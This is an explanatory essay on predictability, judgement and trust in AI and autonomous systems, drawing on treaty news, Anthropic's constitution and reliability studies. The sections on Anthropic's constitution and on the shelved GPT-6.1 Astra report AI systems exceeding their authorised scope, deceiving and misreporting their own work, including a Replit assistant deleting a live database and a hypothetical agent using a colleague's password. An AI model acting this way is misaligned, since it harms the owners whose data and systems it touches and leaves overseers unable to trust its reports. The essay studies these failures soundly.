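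Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva start negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) says that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

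The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the countries agreed to "develop" an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to do this and may recommend that the result become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". But the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

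Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing law still applies to these weapons. But the 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so a single state can block any new rule, including a ban on weapons that their own users can't predict.

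## Fixed rules or judgement in unforeseen situations

A treaty that limits autonomous weapons to radars and warships settles in advance what a machine may do. Fixed rules like this work well if their writers can foresee the right action in every situation the machine will face. But if people could do that for every task, they could write down the right actions and have a simple machine carry them out, so they wouldn't need a capable one. According to this argument from competence, people who insist on foreseeing everything a machine does limit it to what they could have worked out themselves.

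Chess programs are the standard example. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, write that Deep Blue's programmers "necessarily sacrificed" their ability to predict its individual moves when they made it superhuman. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play as well as it did, which is the same reasoning as in Yampolskiy's proof.

The same limit applies outside games. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, and a doctor picks it 80% of the time and a machine 95% of the time. In at least 15% of cases, the machine is right and the doctor is wrong, so if she predicts the machine's choice by assuming it will prescribe what she would, she will be wrong at least that often. If the hospital only accepts a machine whose every choice she can foresee in this way, that machine can't be right more than 80% of the time.

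The argument is weaker when people don't use a machine for its decisions. A hospital robot that always takes the obvious route from the pharmacy to the ward still saves a nurse the walk. People can also check many answers that they couldn't have found. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051, for example, is easier than finding those factors. Similarly, a doctor may be able to check a machine's proposal before anyone acts on it, even if she couldn't have predicted it. She may also be able to predict the outcome without predicting the action, as with a chess program.

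### Chess moves and loan decisions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want AI systems that take over social functions to be "predictable to those they govern". They compare this with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges should follow past decisions whenever possible. They say this principle may seem incomprehensible to an engineer, because it has courts repeat old decisions even when they could now make better ones.

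Courts follow precedent partly because people plan around what they expect courts to do. If courts have upheld a certain kind of contract for 50 years, two companies can sign one without asking a judge first. A court that reconsidered the question each time might reach slightly better decisions, but nobody could rely on them in advance.

We can accept that Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable because nobody had to plan their life around them. But a family deciding whether to sell their house needs to know whether a bank will lend them the money for another.

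A bank can let many applicants know in advance that they will get a loan and still use a complicated model. It could publish conditions under which it will always lend, and use the model to decide the other applications. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants meet the conditions, and the model would have refused 12 of them. The bank has to make those 12 loans, but 600 people know the answer before they apply, and the bank still gets the model's full accuracy on the other 400.

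### When a rule does less harm than better judgement

A machine that follows a fixed rule acts on a few facts that its designer chose in advance, while one that uses judgement weighs whatever facts seem relevant at the time. The rule fails when the designer left out something important, and judgement fails when the machine weighs the facts badly.

A machine with good judgement may make fewer mistakes than a rule and still do more harm. The figures in this table are invented.

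| | Ordinary errors (harm 1 each) | Severe errors (harm 50 each) | Expected harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 4% of cases | none | 0.04 |
| Judgement | 2% of cases | 0.1% of cases | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |

Judgement makes about half as many errors here but does 75% more harm. Any one of these changes would make it the better choice:

- a severe error does less than 20 units of harm,
- severe errors happen in fewer than one case in 2,500, or
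- the rule errs in more than 7% of cases.

The last of these can happen even if nobody changes the rule. The rule's 4% might be an average of 2% in situations that the designer foresaw and 42% in unforeseen ones, if unforeseen situations make up 5% of all cases. If their share rises above 12.5%, the rule does more harm than judgement, assuming that judgement copes with the new mix of cases as well as it did with the old. A rule therefore suits a hospital corridor better than a disaster area, where unforeseen situations are more common.

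A designer can also combine fixed rules with judgement, using judgement for most decisions and a constraint to prevent the worst ones. If the constraint stops nine in ten severe errors, the expected harm falls to 0.025, which is lower than with either method alone. The constraint will sometimes stop the right action too. If each such mistake does 1 unit of harm, the combination does less expected harm than the rule alone as long as these mistakes occur in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

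In practice, the designer doesn't have a table like this one. Someone who tests the machine's judgement on 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no severe errors, and would then conclude that judgement does half as much harm as the rule. To be 95% confident that severe errors happen in fewer than one case in 2,500, the tester needs about 7,500 cases without a severe error. A short rule is easier to examine, because a tester can read it and look for situations where it would go wrong. This is a reason to prefer the rule when severe harm is possible and there has been little testing, even if the machine's judgement seems better so far.

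### What Anthropic leaves to judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its language model, Claude, to behave. It describes two broad approaches to guiding the model: clear rules and decision procedures, or good judgement. Anthropic mostly chooses judgement, and explains the reasons behind its guidance instead of only giving instructions.

Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but objects that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly. It thinks a model that faces many new situations needs broad principles it can extend to them.

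Anthropic keeps absolute limits, which it calls hard constraints, for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. For example, Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. This division fits the arithmetic above. One wrong answer about a bioweapon could be catastrophic, so it makes sense to refuse even if a few refusals are mistakes. A rigid rule about cover letters would produce many poor answers and prevent little harm.

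Anthropic justifies relying on judgement partly on the grounds that people trust experienced senior professionals to use theirs instead of following rigid checklists. The comparison is only partly convincing. Even experienced airline captains use checklists for steps that would be disastrous to forget. Professionals have also usually earned that trust over years of supervised work. A flaw in one model's judgement can affect every conversation in which the same situation comes up, whereas a surgeon with a blind spot harms only her own patients.

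Publishing a model's principles helps outsiders predict its behaviour to some extent. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, but that it also defines terms, gives examples and ranks priorities. Someone who has read the ranking can often foresee which of two conflicting considerations should take priority, but not what the model will write.

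A hard constraint in such a document is also weaker than a technical restriction, because the company has to train the model to obey it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A company that needs to keep its database shouldn't give an assistant permission to delete it.

### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps

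Engineers who build software around a language model can choose how much to leave to its judgement. They can build a fixed workflow, where they write the sequence of steps and the model only does the work within each one, or an agent, where the model also chooses the steps.

An airline's refund workflow might find the booking, read the fare rules, calculate the amount, then pay or refuse. An auditor can check both possible paths. An agent that chooses one of six tools at each of ten steps could follow any of about 60 million sequences. But suppose the airline moved a customer's flight, and she wants to travel a day earlier so that she doesn't miss a funeral. The workflow has no step for this, while an agent could look up the schedule change, find the policy on exceptions and offer her another flight.

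The workflow can still be the better choice if staff handle the exceptions. Suppose the workflow handles 900 of every 1,000 requests and gets 9 wrong, while staff handle the other 100 correctly at $5 each. The agent handles all 1,000 and gets 30 wrong. The workflow costs $500 more in wages but makes 21 fewer errors, so it is cheaper overall if the average error costs more than about $24.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate may be good enough when a person checks the work, but not when an agent acts alone and nobody can tell which tasks it will get wrong. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can discard the wrong ones, but an airline whose agent issues refunds without review discovers mistakes only after the money has been paid.

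### How consistently agents behave

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

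Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where users could control it. Consistency was still low for every model, and agents that completed a task once often failed it on another attempt.

An agent with low consistency can be much less useful than a consistent agent with the same accuracy. For example, two agents might each succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always succeeds at the same six tasks out of ten, so its consistency score is 1 and its owner can give the other four tasks to a person. The second has a 60% chance of success at every task, and its score is 0.04. In five attempts at a given task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only an 8% chance of succeeding every time.

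Agents may be somewhat less consistent than the published scores suggest. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but with only five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. If they are right, the argument from competence applies here too, since a machine with more good options is harder to predict.

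Newer models did improve in some respects. They broke rules less often, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence was also closer to their actual success rate, but this doesn't always help a user decide which results to check. If an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its confidence is right on average, but a user can't use it to tell failures from successes. Newer models were generally better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent were worse.

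The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. A user who has found that an agent handles "cancel my subscription" correctly can't be sure it will also handle "end my plan" correctly.

A separate measure of consistency is most informative for tasks that agents still often fail, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. Under the scoring formula, an agent with 60% accuracy can have a consistency score as low as 0.04, but the minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails would not need a separate measure of reliability, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

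Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency sometimes isn't desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. They tested only one software set-up for each group of tasks, and say that another could give quite different results. They warn that testing at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate settings.

### Random errors and systematic errors

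If a machine's judgement always fails in the same way, people can learn to allow for it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is systematic and how much is random. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between a machine's average result and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its results from their own average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

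Three hypothetical robots that are supposed to stop 100 cm from a hospital bed show what this share measures.

| Stopping distances on three trips | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109, 110 and 111 cm | 100 | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| 90, 100 and 110 cm | 0 | 66.7 | 100% |
| 99.9, 100 and 100.1 cm | 0 | 0.007 | 100% |

A nurse can allow for the first robot's error because it always stops about 10 cm too far away, but she can't allow for the second's. The third has the same error-incoherence as the second, but its errors are too small to matter.

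Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions from several models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tests covered science and general knowledge, programming, and the models' own attitudes to AI risks. In every setting, a larger share of the error was random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

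Questions that get longer reasoning might simply be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but a larger share of the error in the longer attempts was random.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it is more likely to behave inconsistently than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

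#### Criticisms

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. A very capable system could make tiny errors that are almost all random, like the third robot's, and still pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM also says that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, so the abstract emphasises the exceptions.

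*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The extra variety in answers would then come from the questions rather than from a change in the model as it reasons.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised, but he defended the paper itself. In his view, the effect of size is complex but the effect of task length is "extremely robust". He also argued that a model whose errors are mostly random is less dangerous, because when it departs from its training it won't pursue the same wrong goal each time.

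The correlation with length is the best-supported result, and it doesn't depend on any view about future AI. An engineer who gives an agent a long task should expect more of its failures to be one-off mistakes that nobody could have listed in advance. The experiments can't show how a far more capable system would fail, and the critics are right that a percentage of error is a poor guide to how much damage the error does.

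#### Reducing random errors by repetition

Repeating the work can remove many random errors, but not systematic ones. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of three attempts is right 89.6% of the time. If the machine gets the same 20% of questions wrong every time, voting changes nothing. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change.

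Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't reset its surroundings and try again. An airline, for example, can't take a majority vote over three refunds it has already paid. It can have the agent prepare each refund three times and pay only when the amounts match, but this triples the computing and sends more cases to staff.

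### A capable model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed users' intentions and the company's standards of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes exceeded its authorised scope in other simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

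OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

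The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it had less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles.

Suppose an agent has to update a sales report but can't open one of the files. It could stop, look for another copy in a folder it has permission to use, or log in with a colleague's saved password. If training rewards only finished reports, the second and third options earn the same reward. A fixed rule could make the agent ask the user about every obstacle, but if it meets ten in a day and only two would lead it to exceed its permissions, the user has to answer ten questions to prevent two violations. To ask only in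 those two cases, the agent needs judgement that a simple rule can't supply.

False reports make the problem worse. If the agent honestly reports how it got the file, the user can change the password and correct the agent, but if the report is false, the user won't know that either is needed. An owner can tolerate some unpredictable actions as long as people can find out about them afterwards, so a model that acts outside its scope and misreports its work is more dangerous than one with either fault alone.

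Jain spoke of a trade-off, but also of a "bar" that the model didn't quite meet. So OpenAI treated scope and honesty as constraints when it decided on the release, and better performance couldn't make up for falling short. The press accounts don't give failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how high the bar was or how far the model fell below it.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI said it would look for the cause, reuse the same base model, and train later versions with rewards for the correct behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and called it its most capable model for complex professional projects. Users therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer than they would have for GPT-6.1, depending on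 when in October it would have appeared. The delay was worthwhile if the new model stays within its scope and reports its work honestly. Bloomberg's article describes better documents and more efficient work, but doesn't give results for either of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

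## Does predictability justify trust?

Anyone who gives work to a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra has to decide how much of that work to check. Supporters of predictable design often argue that it helps with this decision, because people can trust a machine when they know what to expect from it. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. People rely on a machine well only if they can foresee where it will succeed and where it will fail.
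2. Designing the machine for predictability gives them that foresight.
3. The gain from better reliance is greater than the efficiency lost.

If all three are true of a machine, its designer should make it predictable, even if another design would be faster or more accurate. The goal is for people to use each machine where it works and avoid it where it doesn't, rather than to trust machines more.

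### Trust, reliance and calibration

Many researchers take their definitions of trust and reliance from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help you achieve your goals when the result is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, such as handing a task to the machine. A nurse may trust the hospital's robot but carry the medicines herself because loading it takes too long. Another may distrust the robot but use it on a night shift because nobody else is free.

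Trust in a machine is calibrated when the machine seems as trustworthy as it actually is (Wischnewski et al., 2023). Trusting a machine too much leads to overreliance, which Lee and See call misuse. They mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew didn't step in when the automated navigation failed. Trusting a machine too little leads to underreliance, or disuse. Some paper mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

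Trust can match a machine's average performance and still be of little use. Suppose that a robot arrives on time on 98% of quiet trips and 62% of busy ones, and half of its trips are busy. A nurse who expects it to be on time 80% of the time is right on average, but she may send an urgent medicine with it at midday, when it's busy and she should have carried the medicine herself. She may also carry one herself at night, when it's quiet and the robot would probably have been on time. Lee and See say that trust like hers has poor resolution, because it hardly changes when the machine's capability does. To rely on the robot well, she needs to know which trips are likely to be late.

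Lee and See divide the reasons for trusting a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They put predictability under performance, alongside reliability and ability, so in their account it is only one part of one basis for trust. People can also trust a machine's purpose before they have seen enough of its behaviour to predict it. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what a machine was for began with high trust in its purpose.

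### Whether people need to foresee failures

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about the use of generative AI in software engineering. One of them, who leads development at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most of the model's output is right but nobody can tell which parts are wrong.

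A model saves more time when its user can predict its errors. Suppose an engineer needs ten small programs and takes 12 minutes to write each one, or 120 minutes in total. A model can write all ten almost instantly, but gets two wrong. If she can predict which two, she writes those herself and finishes in 24 minutes. If she can't, she has to check all ten. At 5 minutes per check and 12 per rewrite, she needs 74 minutes. If each check takes 10 minutes, she needs 124, four more than if she had written all the programs herself.

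But the same development lead pointed out that airlines have relied on optimisation software for decades without seeing how it reaches its decisions. About 10,000 crew members wonder why they didn't get the schedule they wanted. He thinks the important thing is to keep measuring the outcome. An airline can reasonably rely on software like this if the schedules are good on average and one bad schedule does little damage.

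The engineer could do the same if the model made fewer mistakes. Suppose she loses two hours later for each error she misses. Using a program without checking it saves 12 minutes, so it is worthwhile as long as fewer than one program in ten is wrong. If two in ten are wrong, she needs to know which ones, but if only one in 20 is wrong, she can use them all unchecked and accept the occasional loss.

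Bosch and colleagues found that organisations establish trust in four ways and often use several of them. Some measure outcomes, some test in stages, some accept a known rate of error, and some surround the model with software that limits what it can do. None of these requires anyone to predict the model's next answer. The first premise is therefore too strong. People need to foresee individual failures when failures are common or serious, but otherwise they can rely on good average performance or a limit on the damage.

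People who trust a system for its average performance still have to predict that the average will hold next month. A consultant told Bosch and colleagues about a $5 million autonomous underwater vehicle whose engineers had extended its autonomy without first repeating their tests. In a controlled trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop. The vehicle's earlier record did not show how it would behave with its new abilities.

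### Predictable machines that work against their users

If a loan-comparison app always recommends the loan that pays its operator the highest commission, anyone who knows this can predict every recommendation, but a borrower shouldn't trust the app to find her a cheap loan. By Lee and See's definition, she has no reason to trust it at all, because it doesn't help her achieve her goals.

If a machine always recommends the expensive loan, a borrower who knows this can look elsewhere. She would find it harder to avoid a machine that recommended the expensive loan only occasionally. Predictability can therefore justify distrust as well as trust. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust".

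Lee and See call loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most fundamental elements of trust between people. In the research they review, trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. Efforts to earn trust by enforcing procedures may also fail if they ignore people's concerns about values. These findings come from relationships between people, and Lee and See warn against applying them carelessly to machines. A machine has no intentions of its own, but it embodies its designers' intentions. Someone who asks whether a loan app is on her side is asking about the company that chose its objective.

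Values matter partly because they help people predict, though a supporter of the argument from trust could reply that this is the only reason they matter. A record of past behaviour covers only situations that have already come up, and knowing what a machine is for helps people guess what it will do in new ones. A borrower who knows that the app maximises commission can foresee that it will push insurance too, if the company starts selling it. But even if she can predict the app perfectly, she still has to ask whether its recommendations are good for her.

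Experts tend to treat predictability as one consideration among several. In a survey described by Doyle and colleagues, a panel's answers about trust in AI and barriers to its adoption produced 248 concepts, which the researchers sorted into 33 groups, with separate groups for predictability, for reliability, and for ethical implementation and fairness. Even *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which ranks predictability above performance, quotes a European expert group's definition of trust that lists benevolence, competence and integrity alongside predictability.

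The practitioners in Bosch and colleagues' interviews came closer to equating predictability with trustworthiness. A lead engineer at a retail bank described a trustworthy process as one that "performs as planned" and that people can audit and trace. An architect of defence surveillance systems wanted each action to have a predictable outcome, and assurance that the system wasn't "talking to some secret server somewhere". The interviewees agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical, but interviewees agreed across industries including telecommunications, banking and defence.

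These practitioners build or run the systems they described, so the plan is theirs. Performing as planned is a good test of trustworthiness for someone who shares the plan, but a bank's customer may not share the bank's. If the bank plans to make refunds difficult, a system that does this every time meets the bank's standard of trustworthiness but not the customer's. Similarly, an autonomous weapon's commander may be able to foresee exactly what it will do, as the Red Cross demands, but this gives the people in its path no reason to trust it.

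### How well people foresee a machine's success

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) compared how well people can predict an AI system and another person at the same task. The task was a computer game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The 119 student participants first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched between half and three quarters of each of 40 recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human player, and guessed whether the ship would land successfully. Only some knew whether the AI or a human was flying. A correct guess could earn them 8 Swiss francs, but they didn't learn the results as they went.

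| | Correct guesses, AI flying | Correct guesses, person flying |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, participants knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, participants knew | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, participants didn't know | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, participants didn't know | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Participants predicted the outcomes of the person's landings better than the AI's in every case, by about 9 percentage points on average. The AI and the person were equally successful, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the gap. In each set, 60% of the landings succeeded, so guessing "success" every time would have been more accurate than participants' predictions for the AI, which were right only about 58% of the time. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn the success rate, but the comparison shows how little they gained by watching more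 than half of a landing.

Participants in the study by Kandul and colleagues also didn't notice that they had predicted the AI player less accurately than the human one. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they thought they had done equally well with both. Their estimates for the AI were close to the truth, so they weren't overconfident in general. But a supervisor who believed that an AI was as easy to predict as a colleague would see no reason to watch it more closely.

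Participants who landed more often in practice were no better at predicting, but they were more confident in their predictions, by about 2 points for each 10-point increase in their own success rate. A company that trains its supervisors to do a machine's job by hand could therefore make them more confident in their forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate. But the experiment compared people who already differed in skill and didn't test training itself.

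The AI tended to land outside the flags and then slide along the ground between them, while people usually steadied the ship above the middle first. Telling participants who was flying did not change their accuracy, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to these landing styles. An AI trained to land as people do might be easier to predict, but nobody tested one, and it might crash more often. People who watched the same AI every day and saw the results might also learn its habits.

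People have also done poorly at predicting language models. In the earlier test with GPT-4, they barely beat random guessing. Together, these results show that a capable machine can still be hard to predict. To find out whether predictable design helps, researchers have to vary the machine's predictability while holding its skill constant.

### What happens when a machine's errors follow a pattern

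Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, varied a software agent's reliability and predictability separately. Thirty people played a game where they defended cities from falling missiles. The agent aimed, but participants could take over the aiming at any time, and only they could fire. The reliable agents would hit about 70% of the missiles on their own, and the unreliable ones about 30%. At each level of reliability, one agent was predictable because it always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while the other missed in random directions.

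Each participant played 90-second rounds with each agent and without any agent. The table shows the averages. Participants reported their workload on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means more demanding work, and rated their trust from 1 to 11.

| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the participant spent aiming | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 s | | |
| Reliable and predictable | 82% | 5.3 s | 9.6 | 7.8 |
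| Reliable but unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 s | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable but predictable | 60% | 24.2 s | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable and unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 s | 15.5 | 2.2 |

When both agents were reliable, participants trusted the predictable one more, left the aiming to it for longer and found the work easier. They also destroyed more missiles with it, which suggests that the extra trust was justified. The two agents performed equally well alone, but the predictable one was better to work with because a person could learn to correct its errors.

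With unreliable agents, predictability reduced workload slightly and made no difference to trust. It is somewhat reassuring that regular behaviour did not lull participants into giving a bad agent a higher rating than it deserved. However, they spent only a few minutes with each agent and could see every miss. People may take longer to notice a bad machine when its errors are hidden, as in a long report.

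Lee and See describe similar results from older experiments, in which a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. People would also rely on a faulty machine if they knew about the fault beforehand. Suppose a pump always delivers 10% less than its setting. An operator who knows this can set it about 11% higher to get the right amount. If another pump is off by an unpredictable amount, up to 2% in either direction, the operator can't correct the error. Preferring the first pump makes sense if someone will make the correction. Otherwise the second is better, even if it makes people uneasy.

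Designers can also raise trust without helping people predict what a machine will do. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a street address and photographs of the organisation. In another study, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A higher trust rating is therefore weak evidence that a design has made a machine easier to predict. People in the tea-order experiment trusted the robot less when it reached for cups in roundabout ways, but that alone doesn't show that they could tell when it would fail.

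### How much efficiency better reliance is worth

The missile experiment gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a designer could give up for predictability. Participants destroyed 82% of the missiles with a predictable agent that hit 70% alone, and 60% with a predictable agent that hit 30% alone. With an unpredictable agent that hit 70% alone, they destroyed 72%. If the team's results rise linearly with the predictable agent's accuracy, one that hit about 52% alone would also have led to 72%. The designer could then give up up to 18 points of the agent's own accuracy before the team did worse than with the unpredictable agent.

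Nobody tested an agent in that range, and the relationship may not be linear. Lee and See report some evidence that trust falls quickly once a machine's reliability drops below a certain level. Estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the machine and the situation. If a designer gives up too much accuracy, people may stop using the machine. Participants spent almost as long aiming with the unreliable but predictable agent as with no agent, and hit no more missiles.

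People may not use an efficient machine if they distrust it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) notes that drivers who distrust an automated car keep control of it even when the automation would be safer and more efficient. Suppose a complicated route planner would save a driver 20% of her travel time, but she follows it on only 40% of trips because she can't make sense of its routes. She saves 8% overall. A simpler planner that would save 12%, and that she follows on 90% of trips, saves her 10.8%. The complicated planner saves her more time only if she follows it on more than 54% of trips.

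Lee and See describe a trade-off between "trustworthy" automation, which performs well but may need algorithms that are very hard to understand, and "trustable" automation, which people can judge correctly. They think a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, but they present this as a question for research and don't say how often that is the case.

Disuse can also reinforce itself. An operator can observe an autonomous controller only while it runs, so if she switches it off early, she learns nothing more about it and her trust doesn't recover. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust may lead one person to use a machine all the time and another never to use it. A machine that is easy to predict in its first week may therefore keep users whom a better but more confusing machine would lose permanently.

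Predictability doesn't help with every cause of disuse, though. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well, even though the system was based on their own behaviour and so should have been familiar to them.

A designer may also be able to help people anticipate what a machine will do without making the machine simpler. When pilots knew that a tool for predicting the paths of aircraft was only partly reliable, they divided their attention better between the tool and the raw data. Training had a similar benefit for air traffic controllers whose decision aids worked better in some situations than in others. Both groups relied on their tools more appropriately, and the tools lost no efficiency.

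In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) varied whether software agents told people about their surroundings, their actions or the reasons for those actions. This made no significant difference to how predictable the agents were. The task was simple, so people may have been able to predict all the agents anyway.

### When good performance makes people careless

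A machine can perform so smoothly that people stop watching it. In experiments from the early 1990s that Lee and See review, people with several tasks were poor at noticing when a highly reliable automatic system failed. In an earlier study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Researchers later found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rare faults.

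This carelessness, which researchers call complacency, can cancel out an improvement. If a machine fails on one task in 100 and an alert supervisor catches 90% of the failures, one task in 1,000 goes wrong. If a better version fails half as often, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of the failures, 2.5 tasks in 1,000 go wrong. With a version that failed only once in 1,000 tasks, the supervisor could stop watching and the result would be no worse than at the start. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when a machine has improved enough for people to relax, but not enough to work unsupervised.

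The objection that people stop watching machines they trust applies more to machines that rarely fail than to machines that fail predictably, like a car that has trouble detecting pedestrians at night. A machine that fails at random needs constant watching, which experiments suggest people do badly. But a machine that behaves regularly can still fail outside its usual pattern. A nurse who has seen a robot come down the same corridor at the same time every day for a year may not look up on the day it carries the wrong medicines.

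People can miss a machine's failures without having trusted it too much. Lee and See mention that they may instead be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. If a machine becomes ten times as reliable, it can be right to check it less often and spend the time on other work, even though a few more of its failures will get through. A trusting attitude also doesn't necessarily make people inattentive. In one study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low.

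Designers can reduce complacency by briefly returning an automated task to the operator. In a simulated flight, participants steered and managed the fuel while monitoring an automated engine display. After they did the engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes, they became much better at noticing later failures of the automation.
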